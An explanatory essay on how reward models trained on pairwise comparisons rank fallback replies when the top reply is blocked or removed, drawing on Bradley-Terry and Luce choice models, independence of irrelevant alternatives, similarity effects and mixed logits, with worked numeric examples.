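# Do reward models learned from pairwise comparisons rank fallback options sensibly when the preferred option disappears?

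## How comparisons become scores, and what a fallback is

A reward model is a neural network that takes a request to an AI system (the prompt) and one possible reply, and assigns the reply a single number, its score. Companies that build chat assistants use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The companies collect many such judgements, train the reward model to predict them, and then use its scores to pick replies or to train the assistant. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Normally the system uses the reply with the highest score. When it can't, it falls back on the reply with the next-highest score, so the order below the top matters too.

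### From comparisons to scores

Raters, the people or AI systems whose judgements serve as training data, usually see one prompt and two replies. In *Lecture 2* of his online course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert uses the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence." One reply names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air scatters short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other says the colour comes from light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The rater picks the first, and the pair goes into the training data with the first reply marked as chosen and the second as rejected.

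Some raters use finer scales. Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes a five-point scale that allows a tie, and an eight-point scale from early work on Anthropic's Claude that forces the rater to lean one way. Almost everyone then reduces the answers to chosen and rejected before training, which discards how strongly the rater preferred one response. The reward model's single score has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length.

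Turning verdicts into scores takes a rule that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring reply's chance rises to 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3. Adding 10 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score means little by itself. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, adds that comparisons determine score differences only between replies that the data cover.

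Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe what would have to be true of raters for the formula to hold. Each reply has one fixed underlying value. Each rater perceives that value with a personal bias added, and picks whichever reply then looks better. The difference between the rater's two biases follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose cumulative form is σ. Under these assumptions, raters who disagree are perceiving the same underlying values with different biases. But two groups that want different things can produce exactly the same split, and the formula treats the two cases alike.

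Training adjusts the network until the formula gives high probability to the verdicts that raters actually gave. The quantity to push down, the loss, is for each comparison

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose 100 raters compare the two sky replies and 75 pick the first. The average loss is 0.69 if the replies have equal scores and 0.56 if the first scores 1.1 higher. At a gap of 2, the loss rises to 0.63 because the added loss from the 25 raters who chose the second reply outweighs the reduction from the other 75. The loss is lowest when the formula predicts a 75% chance of picking the first reply, which happens at a gap of ln(75/25), or about 1.10.

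Real training data rarely contain 100 verdicts on one pair. Sun and colleagues point out that each reply typically appears in only one comparison, so N replies come with N/2 verdicts. They contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two AI models' answers. Its 130 models shared more than 1.7 million votes, plenty to fit one score per model. A single verdict on its own would push the gap between the two scores towards infinity, since the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Reward models avoid this because one network scores every reply from its text, so what it learns from one pair carries over to others.

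The way developers build the pairs especially affects how a reward model ranks the replies below the best one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes a common method in which developers sample N replies to a prompt, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with either a random one of the rest or the worst. Neither version compares the second-best reply with the third-best, so the reward model has to order those two by generalising from other pairs.

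### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n, which means sampling n replies, scoring each one and using the one with the highest score. In a table from Lambert, one prompt has four replies with scores 0.9, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, so the first reply is used, and the fourth would be used if the first were unavailable. Sun and colleagues stress that changing the scores without changing their order doesn't change which reply is picked.

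Developers can also train the language model itself against the scores. They adjust it to raise the average score of what it writes, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The best possible result has a known form, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give as

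$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where x is the prompt, y a reply, π_ref the starting model's probability of writing that reply, and β the strength of the penalty. Take Lambert's four scores, set β to 0.1, and let the starting model write the four replies equally often and nothing else. The trained model then writes the first reply 87% of the time and the fourth 12%. Block the first and sample again, and the fourth comes up 94% of the time.

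However, a trained model's most likely fallback is not necessarily the reply with the second-highest score. If the starting model wrote the third reply (0.4) more than about 20 times as often as the fourth (0.7), the trained model would still produce the third more often despite its lower score. Raheja and Pochhi note that with no penalty, all the probability goes to the top-scored reply. A model trained that far has no fallback, because if its one reply is blocked, sampling again gives the same reply.

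### When the top reply drops out

When the highest-scored option is unavailable, the system falls back on the option with the next-highest score. For example, a safety filter may block the top reply because it contains somebody's phone number. A travel assistant's top plan may rely on an airline booking service that is down. Or a user may read the top plan for moving house, rule out hiring a van, and ask for another option.

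A standard reward model computes each score from the prompt and one reply, without using the other replies, so removing a reply never reorders the rest. If the 0.9 is removed from Lambert's list, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 remain, in that order. Several different conditions in choice theory, all called independence of irrelevant alternatives, concern properties of this sort. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) treats the separateness of the scores as a practical advantage, because a score that stands on its own can serve as a threshold or a filter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the same property among the limitations of the Bradley-Terry model.

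Not every reward model yields such a list. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes two models that the developers of a production chat system trained side by side. One scores each reply alone, and its scores guide the training of the chat model. The other takes two replies together and outputs which is better. A model that only compares pairs can rate A above B, B above C and C above A, in which case there is no ranked list from which to remove an option.

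A fixed list of scores therefore always gives a consistent fallback. Consistency alone means little, since an alphabetical list has it too. It is harder to tell whether the next-highest-scoring reply is the right one, and people can mean different things by "right".

### Three standards for the right fallback

Suppose 100 raters consider three replies to a request for a dinner recipe, and their full preferences look like this:

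| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | beef stew | lamb stew | vegetable curry |
| 15 | beef stew | vegetable curry | lamb stew |
| 40 | vegetable curry | beef stew | lamb stew |

Beef stew beats the curry 60 to 40 and the lamb stew 100 to 0, but then the shop runs out of beef.

Of the 100 raters, 55 prefer the curry to the lamb. The curry is the *fallback for the group*, the remaining option that the raters as a whole prefer. But only 60 raters have lost their first choice, and 45 of them prefer the lamb. The lamb is the *fallback for those displaced*, the remaining option that the people who wanted the removed one prefer. The group prefers curry only because of the 40 raters who ranked it first, and they can still have it. Bradley-Terry scores fitted to these votes rank beef first, curry second and lamb last, so a reward model that learned these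 scores would select curry.

Which of the two standards fits depends on who the result affects. A company that writes one answer for all its customers has reason to care about the whole group, while an assistant that has just withdrawn the reply a particular user wanted has more reason to care about people like that user.

A third standard is *what the same rater would choose from the smaller menu*, where the menu is the set of options available at the time of the choice. A reward model can fail this standard even with a single rater. Someone who prefers curry to lamb when those are the only two options might still choose lamb if she had wanted beef stew and then learned it was gone. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists dependence on context and framing among the ways real preferences depart from the theory behind RLHF, and a score computed from one reply at a time can't account for this dependence.

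The three standards can lead to different replies only if raters disagree with one another or a rater's preferences change with the menu.

### Two kinds of removal

So far, the option has disappeared at the moment of choice, after training fixed the scores. Someone can also delete an option from the comparisons before fitting the scores, and this can reverse the ranking of the remaining options.

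*Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022), a paper on voting rules, has a small example. Of 100 voters, 62 prefer a to b and 38 prefer b to a. A third option, b2, is a near-copy of b that every voter ranks just below b. If an option gets one point for each rival it beats on each ballot, b has 138 points, a has 124 and b2 has 38. When b2 is removed and the points are recounted, a leads b 62 to 38, even though no voter has changed their mind about a and b.

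Bradley-Terry scores behave the same way on these ballots. When the scores are fitted to a and b alone, a scores 0.49 above b. When they are fitted to all three pairs, b scores 0.21 above a, which corresponds to a 55% chance that a voter prefers b, though only 38% do. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains why. If comparisons are unlimited and each reply's score can vary freely, minimising the Bradley-Terry loss ranks replies by their average win rate against the other replies in the data, and that average changes when the other replies change.

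This could not happen if the voters followed the Bradley-Terry formula. One set of score gaps would then fit every pair, and deleting an option would not change the gaps between the others. The ballots above don't fit the formula. Since b and b2 lose to a at the same rate, they should split the votes evenly when compared with each other, but b wins every time. When an order flips after refitting, either the formula does not describe the raters or there are too few data to determine the order.

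Data can be thin even when there are many votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) finds that removing a small share of the comparisons and refitting can change the top places in rankings of AI models like Chatbot Arena's, which are based on Bradley-Terry scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) warns that these scores also become unreliable when the comparisons are biased, or when the models fall into groups with few comparisons between them.

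In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) give the clearest demonstration for reward models that score text. They had an OpenAI model write many answers to the prompt "Describe Paris" and play three types of rater who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. They then trained a reward model on two versions of the comparisons, with and without additional near-duplicate answers. Answers about romance got the highest average score without the near-duplicates, and answers about art did with them. Deleting these near-duplicates from the data therefore moved the top place from art to romance. They designed the experiment to show the problem, used an AI system in place of human raters, and draw no conclusion about how common the problem is in practice.

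Using a filter to block one reply to one user is the harmless kind of removal. But if a developer removes near-duplicates or a whole category of replies from the training data and retrains the model, a different reply may come second, so the developer has to check the ranking again.

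## Three conditions called independence of irrelevant alternatives

Blocking a reply doesn't change a standard reward model's scores for the other replies, but deleting it from the training data can reorder them. People discuss both facts under the name *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), which covers several conditions, and a procedure can satisfy one while violating another. Luce's condition is about how often people choose each option, contraction consistency is about which option one chooser picks, and Arrow's condition is about how a group's ranking depends on its members' rankings.

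### What each condition requires

The psychologist Duncan Luce published his condition in the late 1950s. It deals with choices that vary from person to person, or from one occasion to the next, and it requires the odds between two options to be the same in every menu that contains both. If P(A, M) is the share of choices that go to A from menu M, then for any two menus M and M′ that contain both A and B,

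$$\frac{P(A, M)}{P(B, M)} = \frac{P(A, M')}{P(B, M')}$$

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses this version when discussing reward models. Suppose 50 of 100 people choose A from a menu of three, 30 choose B and 20 choose C. If A disappears, the condition requires the ratio of B to C to stay at 3 to 2, which gives B 60 people and C 40. If everyone who chose B or C keeps that choice, 30 of A's 50 supporters move to B and 20 move to C. A's supporters then divide in the same ratio as everyone else, so B is the most popular fallback both among them and in the whole group.

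The dinner votes on beef stew, lamb stew and vegetable curry break this condition. With beef on the menu, 40 raters choose the curry and none choose the lamb. Without beef, the split is 55 to 45.

Luce proved that, as long as every option has some chance of beating every other, his condition holds exactly when each option has a fixed positive weight w and people choose in proportion to the weights:

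$$P(A, M) = \frac{w_A}{\sum_{k \in M} w_k}$$

This is Luce's rule, which economists also call the plain logit. The weights for the 100 people above are 5, 3 and 2, or any multiple of those. The rule becomes the Bradley-Terry formula when the menu has two options and each weight is written as $e^r$.

Contraction consistency, which the economist Amartya Sen calls property alpha, requires that a chooser who picks one option from a menu still pick it when options she did not pick are removed. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, mention a habit that violates this condition, ordering the second-cheapest wine on the list. With bottles at £8, £12 and £20, a customer who does this orders the £12 one. When the £8 bottle sells out, she orders the £20 one, although the £12 bottle is still available.

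Kenneth Arrow's condition applies to voting and other ways of combining opinions, and requires a group's order of A and B to depend only on how each member orders A and B. For example, suppose five raters rank three replies, and a reply gets two points for each first place and one for each second place. Three raters rank the replies A, B, C and the other two rank them B, A, C, so A has 8 points and B has 7. If those two raters switch to B, C, A, then A drops to 6 points and B leads with 7, even though all five raters still order A and B as before. Counting points therefore breaks Arrow's condition, and Bradley-Terry scores pooled across raters can break it in the same way. A majority vote between A and B satisfies it, with A winning 3 to 2 both times.

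Economists also attach Arrow's name to a condition on a single chooser, which amounts to contraction consistency when she picks exactly one option from each menu. Luce described his axiom as a probabilistic version of Arrow's principle. In *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) show in what sense he was right by proving that the axiom combines two requirements. The options people ever choose from each menu must obey Arrow's condition on choice, and the shares must rescale in proportion when the menu shrinks. Without the second requirement, B and C could split 60 to 40 in one menu and 5 to 95 in another.

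### When the chosen option disappears

Contraction consistency applies only when the removed options are ones the chooser passed over. A system needs a fallback when the chosen option itself is removed, and the condition does not constrain that fallback. Someone who picks A from A, B and C satisfies it whether she picks B or C once A is removed. Her choice of A is compatible with thinking B nearly as good as A and C terrible, or C nearly as good and B terrible.

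Luce's condition has a similar gap. If all 100 people choose A, then B and C have no votes, so there are no odds between them to preserve. The condition restricts what happens after A disappears only if some people were already choosing B or C.

A single order that held in every menu would determine which option someone falls back on when her preferred one disappears. Kalai and colleagues start from the known result that someone who satisfies contraction consistency in every possible menu chooses as if she had a single ranking and always took the best option available. Her choices between pairs reveal that ranking. They can't form a cycle, with A chosen over B, B over C and C over A, because the option she picks from all three must also win both of its pairs, and in a cycle each option loses one. From a larger menu, she must pick the option that beats each of the others in a pair, since any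 other pick would contradict her choice in one of those pairs.

Removing A from a menu of three leaves only B and C. A direct comparison of B with C therefore tests the fallback, at least if having seen A makes no difference. With a fourth option, D, removing A leaves B, C and D, and no comparison of two options presents that menu. A rater can prefer B to C, B to D and C to D, and still pick C when she sees all three. That would break contraction consistency, but nobody could detect this from her pairwise choices. In practice, a developer who samples 16 replies and blocks the best one has 15 left, while the raters saw only two at a time.

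A system that always uses the highest-scoring available reply satisfies contraction consistency, because removing a lower-scoring reply can't change which score is highest. Choice probabilities calculated from the scores by Luce's rule satisfy Luce's condition. Arrow's condition compares the orders that would result from different sets of judgements, so it doesn't apply to a single finished list.

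Even so, the second option on the list matches what raters would pick only if raters rank the options in a stable order and the model has learned that order.

### From pairs to larger menus

Most reward models learn from pairs, and Luce's condition places no restriction on pairs by themselves. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, point out that it is empty there, because the only menus smaller than a pair contain one option, which everyone then chooses. The Bradley-Terry model does assume something about pairs, namely Luce's *product rule*. Writing P(A > B) for the chance that a rater prefers A to B, the rule requires, for any three options,

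$$P(A > B)\,P(B > C)\,P(C > A) = P(B > A)\,P(C > B)\,P(A > C)$$

This means the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. If 80% of raters prefer A to B (4 to 1) and 60% prefer B to C (3 to 2), the odds of A over C must be 6 to 1, so about 86% must prefer A to C. If only 70% do, majorities still rank the options A, B, C, but no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits all three percentages, so the fitted scores can only approximate them.

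Extended to menus by Luce's rule, the model also predicts how raters choose among all three replies. The odds above correspond to weights of 6, 1.5 and 1, so 70.6% of raters should choose A, 17.6% B and 11.8% C. This prediction can fail even when pairwise data fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. In an example from Xu and colleagues, three replies guess somebody's favourite pet. Half the people want "dog", and the other half are equally happy with "cat" or "feline". Every pair splits 50–50, so the product rule holds. But when all three are offered, the shares are 50%, 25% and 25%, while Luce's rule predicts a third each.

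Alós-Ferrer and Mihm generalise the product rule to data from any mixture of menus. One of their examples uses choices from A, B and C together, plus comparisons of each with a fourth option, D. Luce's original condition can't be tested on these data because no two menus share more than one option, and the product rule can't be tested on the pairs alone because they form no cycle. But no weights can fit the data if A beats D more often than B beats D, while B is chosen more often than A from the menu of three. A developer could use this design to check Luce's rule by having raters compare every reply with one reference reply and choose from a few larger menus.

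Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't need Luce's rule. The rule matters when developers train on choices from larger menus. It also describes what happens when they block replies from a language model trained with a KL penalty.

### Blocking replies from a trained model

The best possible language model under a KL penalty, which researchers call the optimal policy, has the form given earlier: π*(y) is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$ divided by a total, Z, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now let a filter reject some replies, and let the system redraw until it gets one from the set S of replies that pass. The probability of ending up with y is

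$$q(y) = \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\sum_{s \in S} \pi^*(s)}$$

For two replies y and z that both pass, the sum cancels when we divide q(y) by q(z), and so does Z:

$$\frac{q(y)}{q(z)} = \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(z)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}\, e^{(r(y) - r(z))/\beta}$$

No blocked reply appears on the right-hand side, so the odds among the rest stay the same. The policy follows Luce's rule, with each reply weighted by its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. With Lambert's four scores, β at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the reply that scores 0.7 is about 20 times as likely as the one that scores 0.4, both before and after the filter blocks the reply that scores 0.9.

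The first equality holds for any fixed set of probabilities, whether or not training produced them. The KL penalty makes a stronger result possible, which is that q is also the best policy among those that never write a blocked reply. For any policy p, the average score minus the penalty equals

$$\beta \ln Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

so the best p is the one closest to π*. A policy that can only write replies in S gets closest by keeping the proportions that π* has within S, and q does exactly that. If a developer retrained with the same scores, starting model and penalty but ruled out the blocked replies, the ideal result would have the same odds as simply redrawing.

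The derivation assumes that the system rejects whole replies. If the system instead forbids continuations while the model is still writing, the odds between the remaining replies can change. For example, suppose a model writes one reply beginning with "Take" 40% of the time, another beginning with "Take" 10% of the time, and a single reply beginning with "Try" the other 50%. Rejecting the 40% reply and redrawing leaves odds of 1 to 5 between the other two. But if the system forbids the more common continuation only after the model has written "Take", the model still begins with "Take" half the time, so each remaining reply comes up half the time.

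This result does not depend on the raters. When a third reply disappears, the policy's odds between the other two stay the same, even if people's odds change.

### When a changed order is reasonable

A chooser can rank options differently on different menus without making a mistake. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms. In one of his examples, a guest at a tea party likes cake but avoids the largest slice, presumably to avoid looking greedy. Offered a large, a medium and a small slice, she takes the medium one. If another guest takes the large slice first, the medium slice is now the largest, so she takes the small one. Her choices violate contraction consistency, even though there is nothing odd about them.

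She would be a difficult rater to learn from. Between any two slices she takes the smaller, so her pairwise choices consistently rank small above medium and medium above large. A model that learned this order would pick the small slice from all three, but she takes the medium one. The model would also get her fallback wrong. If an extra-large slice is added, she takes the large slice, and if the large slice is then removed, she takes the medium one, but the model would still pick the small one.

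*Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) retells another example, from the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A restaurant customer sees steak and fish on the menu and orders fish. The waiter then tells him that frog's legs and fried snails are also available, and the customer switches to steak. He wants neither of the new dishes, but in his experience only good restaurants serve them, and he trusts only a good restaurant to cook a steak.

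Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish between these cases. The customer wants well-cooked food whatever is on the menu, and the extra dishes change only what he knows about the cook. The guest's aim refers to the menu, because a slice can be the largest only in comparison with other slices. A reward model that scores one option at a time could in principle rank the customer's options correctly if the prompt included the missing fact about the restaurant, but it would need information about the other slices to rank the guest's options correctly.

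How an option disappears can also matter. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe an example from Wulf Gaertner and Yongsheng Xu in which a man chooses the government's newspaper while several are on sale. When the government bans all but its own paper and one that mostly supports it, he stops reading newspapers in protest.

The reason for a removal matters just as much when a filter blocks a reply. Suppose a user asks how late the library is open on Sunday. The top-scoring reply is "It's open until five", the next is "It closes at 5 pm on Sundays", and the third advises the user to check the library's website. A fact-checking filter blocks the first reply as false. The second reply now has the highest score, but it makes the same false claim.

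The size of the effect depends on the filter. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer −1 and the advice 0.3, and five o'clock has a 90% chance of being right before the filter runs. The paraphrase is then worth 0.8 on average, so it should rank second. If the filter blocks 95% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, the chance that five o'clock is right drops to 32% once the filter blocks the first reply. The paraphrase is now worth −0.36 on average, so the advice is the better fallback. The advice should outrank the paraphrase whenever the filter is more than about five times as likely to block a wrong answer as a right one. If the first reply had failed for a reason unrelated to its truth, such as a dropped connection, the chance would still be 90% and the paraphrase would still be the better fallback.

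This case doesn't violate contraction consistency, since the removed reply was the chosen one. The same two replies remain whether the chosen reply failed a fact-check or the connection dropped, so a condition that depends only on which options are available can't distinguish the two situations.

### Describing the options more finely

A standard reply to such examples is that they describe the options too coarsely. Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, argues that a description should include every feature that bears on the decision. The guest turns down "the largest slice on the plate", and the medium slice fits that description only after the large one has gone. The medium slice is then a different option in a menu of three than in a menu of two, so her choices no longer conflict. Similarly, steak from an unknown cook is a different option from steak from a good one, and the library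 paraphrase is a different option before and after the fact-check.

This suggests two remedies for a reward model. A developer can add the filter's finding to the prompt and score the remaining replies again, or run the filter on every reply before using any of them. The second remedy resembles a proposal by the economists Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues discuss. Their proposal first removes whatever good manners forbid in a given menu and then applies a fixed order to the rest. If the guest's fixed order is "bigger is better", removing the largest slice leads her to the medium one from three and the small one from two, which matches her choices. A filter that looks at the whole menu can therefore produce sensible choices from a fixed list of scores. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people don't always obey their own norms. Someone who loves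 mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may take the last mango in the bowl, although he would leave the last pear.

Describing options more finely can make it harder to generalize from one menu to another. In the extreme case, each option's description includes the whole menu. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that no choices could then break contraction consistency, because no option would appear in more than one menu. But a choice from one menu would also be no evidence about any other, and a fallback order depends on applying what raters showed in one menu to another.

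To stop short of that, the modeller must decide which differences count, and choices alone don't reveal this. The modeller can redescribe the slices only after learning that the guest cares about manners, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues think the reply supports Sen's point. When someone's choices break the condition, either the modeller has described the options badly or the chooser is incoherent, and the choices don't show which. Neumann accepts that the remaining notion of consistency is less aggressive, but considers it clearer and more resilient.

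Kalai and colleagues try to do without such background knowledge by counting the rankings needed to explain a person's choices. The restaurant customer needs two, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The guest who always takes the second-largest slice follows one simple rule, but needs more rankings as the number of slices grows, three for 8 slices and four for 16. N − 1 rankings can explain any pattern of choices among N options, so an explanation that uses that many explains very little.

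Developers who rescore replies with the filter's finding in the prompt face a version of the same problem, because the new scores are only as reliable as the training comparisons. If no rater ever compared two replies after learning that a similar one was false, the reward model must extrapolate the new ranking from comparisons in which no reply had been found false.

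## Similar options and divided groups

The tea-party guest and the restaurant customer changed their choices when the menu changed. A group's choices can also change with the menu, even if each member's ranking of the options stays the same. This happens most easily when some options are similar.

### Debreu's objection

Luce published his rule in a book in 1959, and the economist Gérard Debreu objected to it in a review a year later. According to Blavatskyy (2024), in *Debreu's choice model*, Debreu's example used three options: a Debussy quartet, Beethoven's eighth symphony, and the same symphony with a different conductor. Economists now usually use an example with buses, which the University of Chicago lecture notes *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) attribute to the economist Daniel McFadden.

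Half of commuters drive and the other half take a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that differs only in colour. No driver has a reason to stop driving, so the car should keep its 50% and the buses should get 25% each. But Luce's rule keeps the odds between the car and the blue bus at 1 to 1. If the two buses are equally popular, each option gets a third, so the rule predicts that a third of the drivers will switch to the bus. The same problem arose with "dog", "cat" and "feline".

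In *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) give an example in which adding similar options reverses a ranking. When one bus runs, 60% choose it and 40% choose the train, whatever the bus's colour. When buses of three colours run, each gets 20% and the train still gets 40%. The train loses to every bus in a pair, yet gets twice the share of any bus when all four options are available. Luce weights that fit the pairs are 3 for each bus and 2 for the train, which would give the train only 18% of choices from the full menu. The psychologist Amos Tversky called this pattern, in which a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles, the similarity effect.

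Whether two options are similar depends on who is choosing. Gul and colleagues call two options duplicates if swapping one for the other never changes how often people choose anything else. A red bus and a blue bus are not duplicates for commuters who care about colour. Two replies can likewise appeal to different people even if they differ only in a date, or to the same people even if they have no sentence in common.

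Options can also overlap in part. In another example from Gul and colleagues, a large airline flies to two cities, while one small airline flies only to the northern city and another only to the southern one. Half the travellers want to go to each city and nobody minds which airline they use, so the large airline carries half of them and the small ones a quarter each. If the northern airline closes, all its passengers should move to the large one. Luce's rule, fitted to those shares, predicts that a third of them will switch to the southern airline, which doesn't fly to their city.

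### Fixed orders and changing odds

This can happen even when everyone chooses rationally. Among 100 commuters, suppose 40 rank the train first. The other 60 rank all three buses above the train, with 20 favouring each colour of bus. Everyone takes the highest available option on their list. If only the red bus and the train run, 60 people take the bus and 40 take the train. If all three buses and the train run, 20 take the red bus and 40 take the train. The odds of red bus to train fall from 3:2 to 1:2, so the group breaks Luce's condition, although every commuter satisfies contraction consistency.

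Luce's rule also describes a population whose tastes vary in a rather special way. As in the Bradley-Terry model, people share one underlying value for each option and differ only in their personal biases, which Xu and colleagues draw independently for each option. A commuter's unusual fondness for the red bus is therefore unrelated to how she feels about the blue one, although in a real population the two would be closely related.

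Choice shares alone don't show whether people differ from one another or whether each person's choices vary. He and Natenzon (2023) interpret choice probabilities both as market shares among rational consumers with different tastes and as one person's variable choices, caused by imperfect information or mistakes. Suppose that in one population half the commuters always drive and half always take a bus, while in another every commuter tosses a coin each morning to decide between car and bus. With two buses, both populations split 50% car, 25% red bus and 25% blue bus, and with one bus both split 50–50. But if the red bus stops running, its regular riders in the first population all take the blue bus, while half of yesterday's red-bus riders in the second will drive today.

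The distinction matters when choosing a fallback for people whose first choice disappears, because their fallback can differ from the whole group's only if a person's first choice reflects a lasting taste.

### An example with three replies

Suppose replies 1 and 2 are short and reply 3 is long. 60% of raters like replies 1 and 2 equally and prefer both to reply 3, and the other 40% prefer reply 3. If the first group splits evenly between replies 1 and 2, the first-choice shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

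Now a filter blocks reply 1. Everyone who chose it moves to reply 2, which then leads reply 3 by 60 to 40. Luce's rule, fitted to the first-choice shares, gives the three replies weights of 3, 3 and 4. It therefore predicts that only 3 in 7 of these raters move to reply 2 and the rest move to reply 3, which would put reply 3 ahead by 57 to 43.

A model that learned only from these first choices would pick the wrong fallback for both the displaced raters and the whole group. The short replies look weak because they split the first choices of the same supporters. Pairwise comparisons avoid this mistake in this case, since reply 2 beats reply 3 by 60 to 40 when raters see only those two.

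### Where the displaced go

Economists measure such movements with the second-choice share, also called the diversion ratio. Among people who first chose option j, it is the fraction who choose k when j disappears. The symbols s_j and s_k denote the shares of people who chose j and k from the full menu.

Under Luce's rule, removing j leaves the other weights alone but shrinks their total, so k's share grows from s_k to s_k/(1 − s_j). The increase is s_j s_k/(1 − s_j). If nobody else changes their choice, this increase comes entirely from the people who had chosen j. Dividing it by their share, s_j, gives the second-choice share:

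$$D_{j \to k} = \frac{s_k}{1 - s_j}$$

In the example, that is 0.3/0.7 for reply 2, or 3 in 7.

Conlon and Mortimer (2021) point out in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* that, whether or not Luce's rule holds, the same fraction is k's share among the people who did *not* choose j. Luce's rule therefore assumes that people who lose j will choose the way people who didn't choose it already do. Most of the raters who didn't choose reply 1 wanted a long answer, so the rule predicts that most of reply 1's supporters will switch to a long answer too. Conlon and Mortimer think antitrust agencies make the same assumption when, lacking better data, they divide a product's lost customers among its rivals by market share.

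We can drop this assumption by dividing the population into types. Type i makes up a fraction π_i of the population, and a share s_ij of its members choose j. Each type follows Luce's rule with its own weights, and the overall share choosing j is s_j = Σ_i π_i s_ij.

When j disappears, two things determine where its supporters go. One is which types they belong to. Type i makes up π_i of the population, but π_i s_ij/s_j of the people who chose j, because types that like j are overrepresented among them. The other is what each type does next. Within type i, Luce's rule sends a fraction s_ik/(1 − s_ij) to k. Multiplying these and adding up over types gives

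$$D_{j \to k} = \sum_i \pi_i \cdot \frac{s_{ij}}{s_j} \cdot \frac{s_{ik}}{1 - s_{ij}}$$

In the three-reply example, the type that likes short answers has a weight of 0.6 and shares of ½, ½ and 0. When reply 1 disappears, this type's term for reply 2 is 0.6 × (0.5/0.3) × (0.5/0.5), which is 1. The other type never chose reply 1 and contributes nothing, so everyone who chose reply 1 moves to reply 2, as they should.

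If reply 3 is removed instead, the formula is undefined. The raters who prefer it never choose anything else, so both s_ik and 1 − s_ij are zero. Their first choices don't show which short reply they would take, so someone would have to ask them.

### One type, one fallback order

With a single type, option k's second-choice share is s_k/(1 − s_j) when option j disappears. The denominator is the same for every k, so the remaining options rank in order of their original shares, and the most popular of them is the predicted fallback. A single list of scores has the same property.

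A film recommender shows what changes when there are two types. Suppose 60% of viewers are comedy fans and 40% are horror fans, and they choose among four films as follows:

| Film | Comedy fans | Horror fans | All viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy A | 50% | 10% | 34% |
| Comedy B | 30% | 10% | 22% |
| Horror A | 10% | 50% | 26% |
| Horror B | 10% | 30% | 18% |

If Comedy A becomes unavailable, 88% of the people who had chosen it are comedy fans. Of those, 60% move to Comedy B (30 out of the remaining 50), while only 11% of the displaced horror fans do. Together, 54% of the displaced viewers choose Comedy B. The next table has the results for every film, with the prediction of Luce's rule, fitted to the shares of all viewers, in brackets:

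| Film removed | To Comedy A | To Comedy B | To Horror A | To Horror B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy A | – | 54% (33%) | 24% (39%) | 22% (27%) |
| Comedy B | 60% (44%) | – | 22% (33%) | 18% (23%) |
| Horror A | 28% (46%) | 23% (30%) | – | 49% (24%) |
| Horror B | 28% (41%) | 21% (27%) | 51% (32%) | – |

Horror B is the least popular fallback when a comedy disappears and the most popular when Horror A disappears. No single order of the four films can produce both results, but the two types of people can, because the mix of people who need a fallback depends on which film disappears.

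Economists call a mixture of this kind a mixed logit, and it can have a few distinct types or a continuous range of tastes. In *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (2000), McFadden and Train proved that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate as closely as desired the choice probabilities of any population whose members each choose what they value most. Train's textbook lists unrestricted substitution patterns among the mixed logit's advantages over the plain logit. A mixed logit still can't reproduce the decoy effect, in which an added option raises another option's share, because adding an option lowers every existing option's share within each type and therefore in the whole population.

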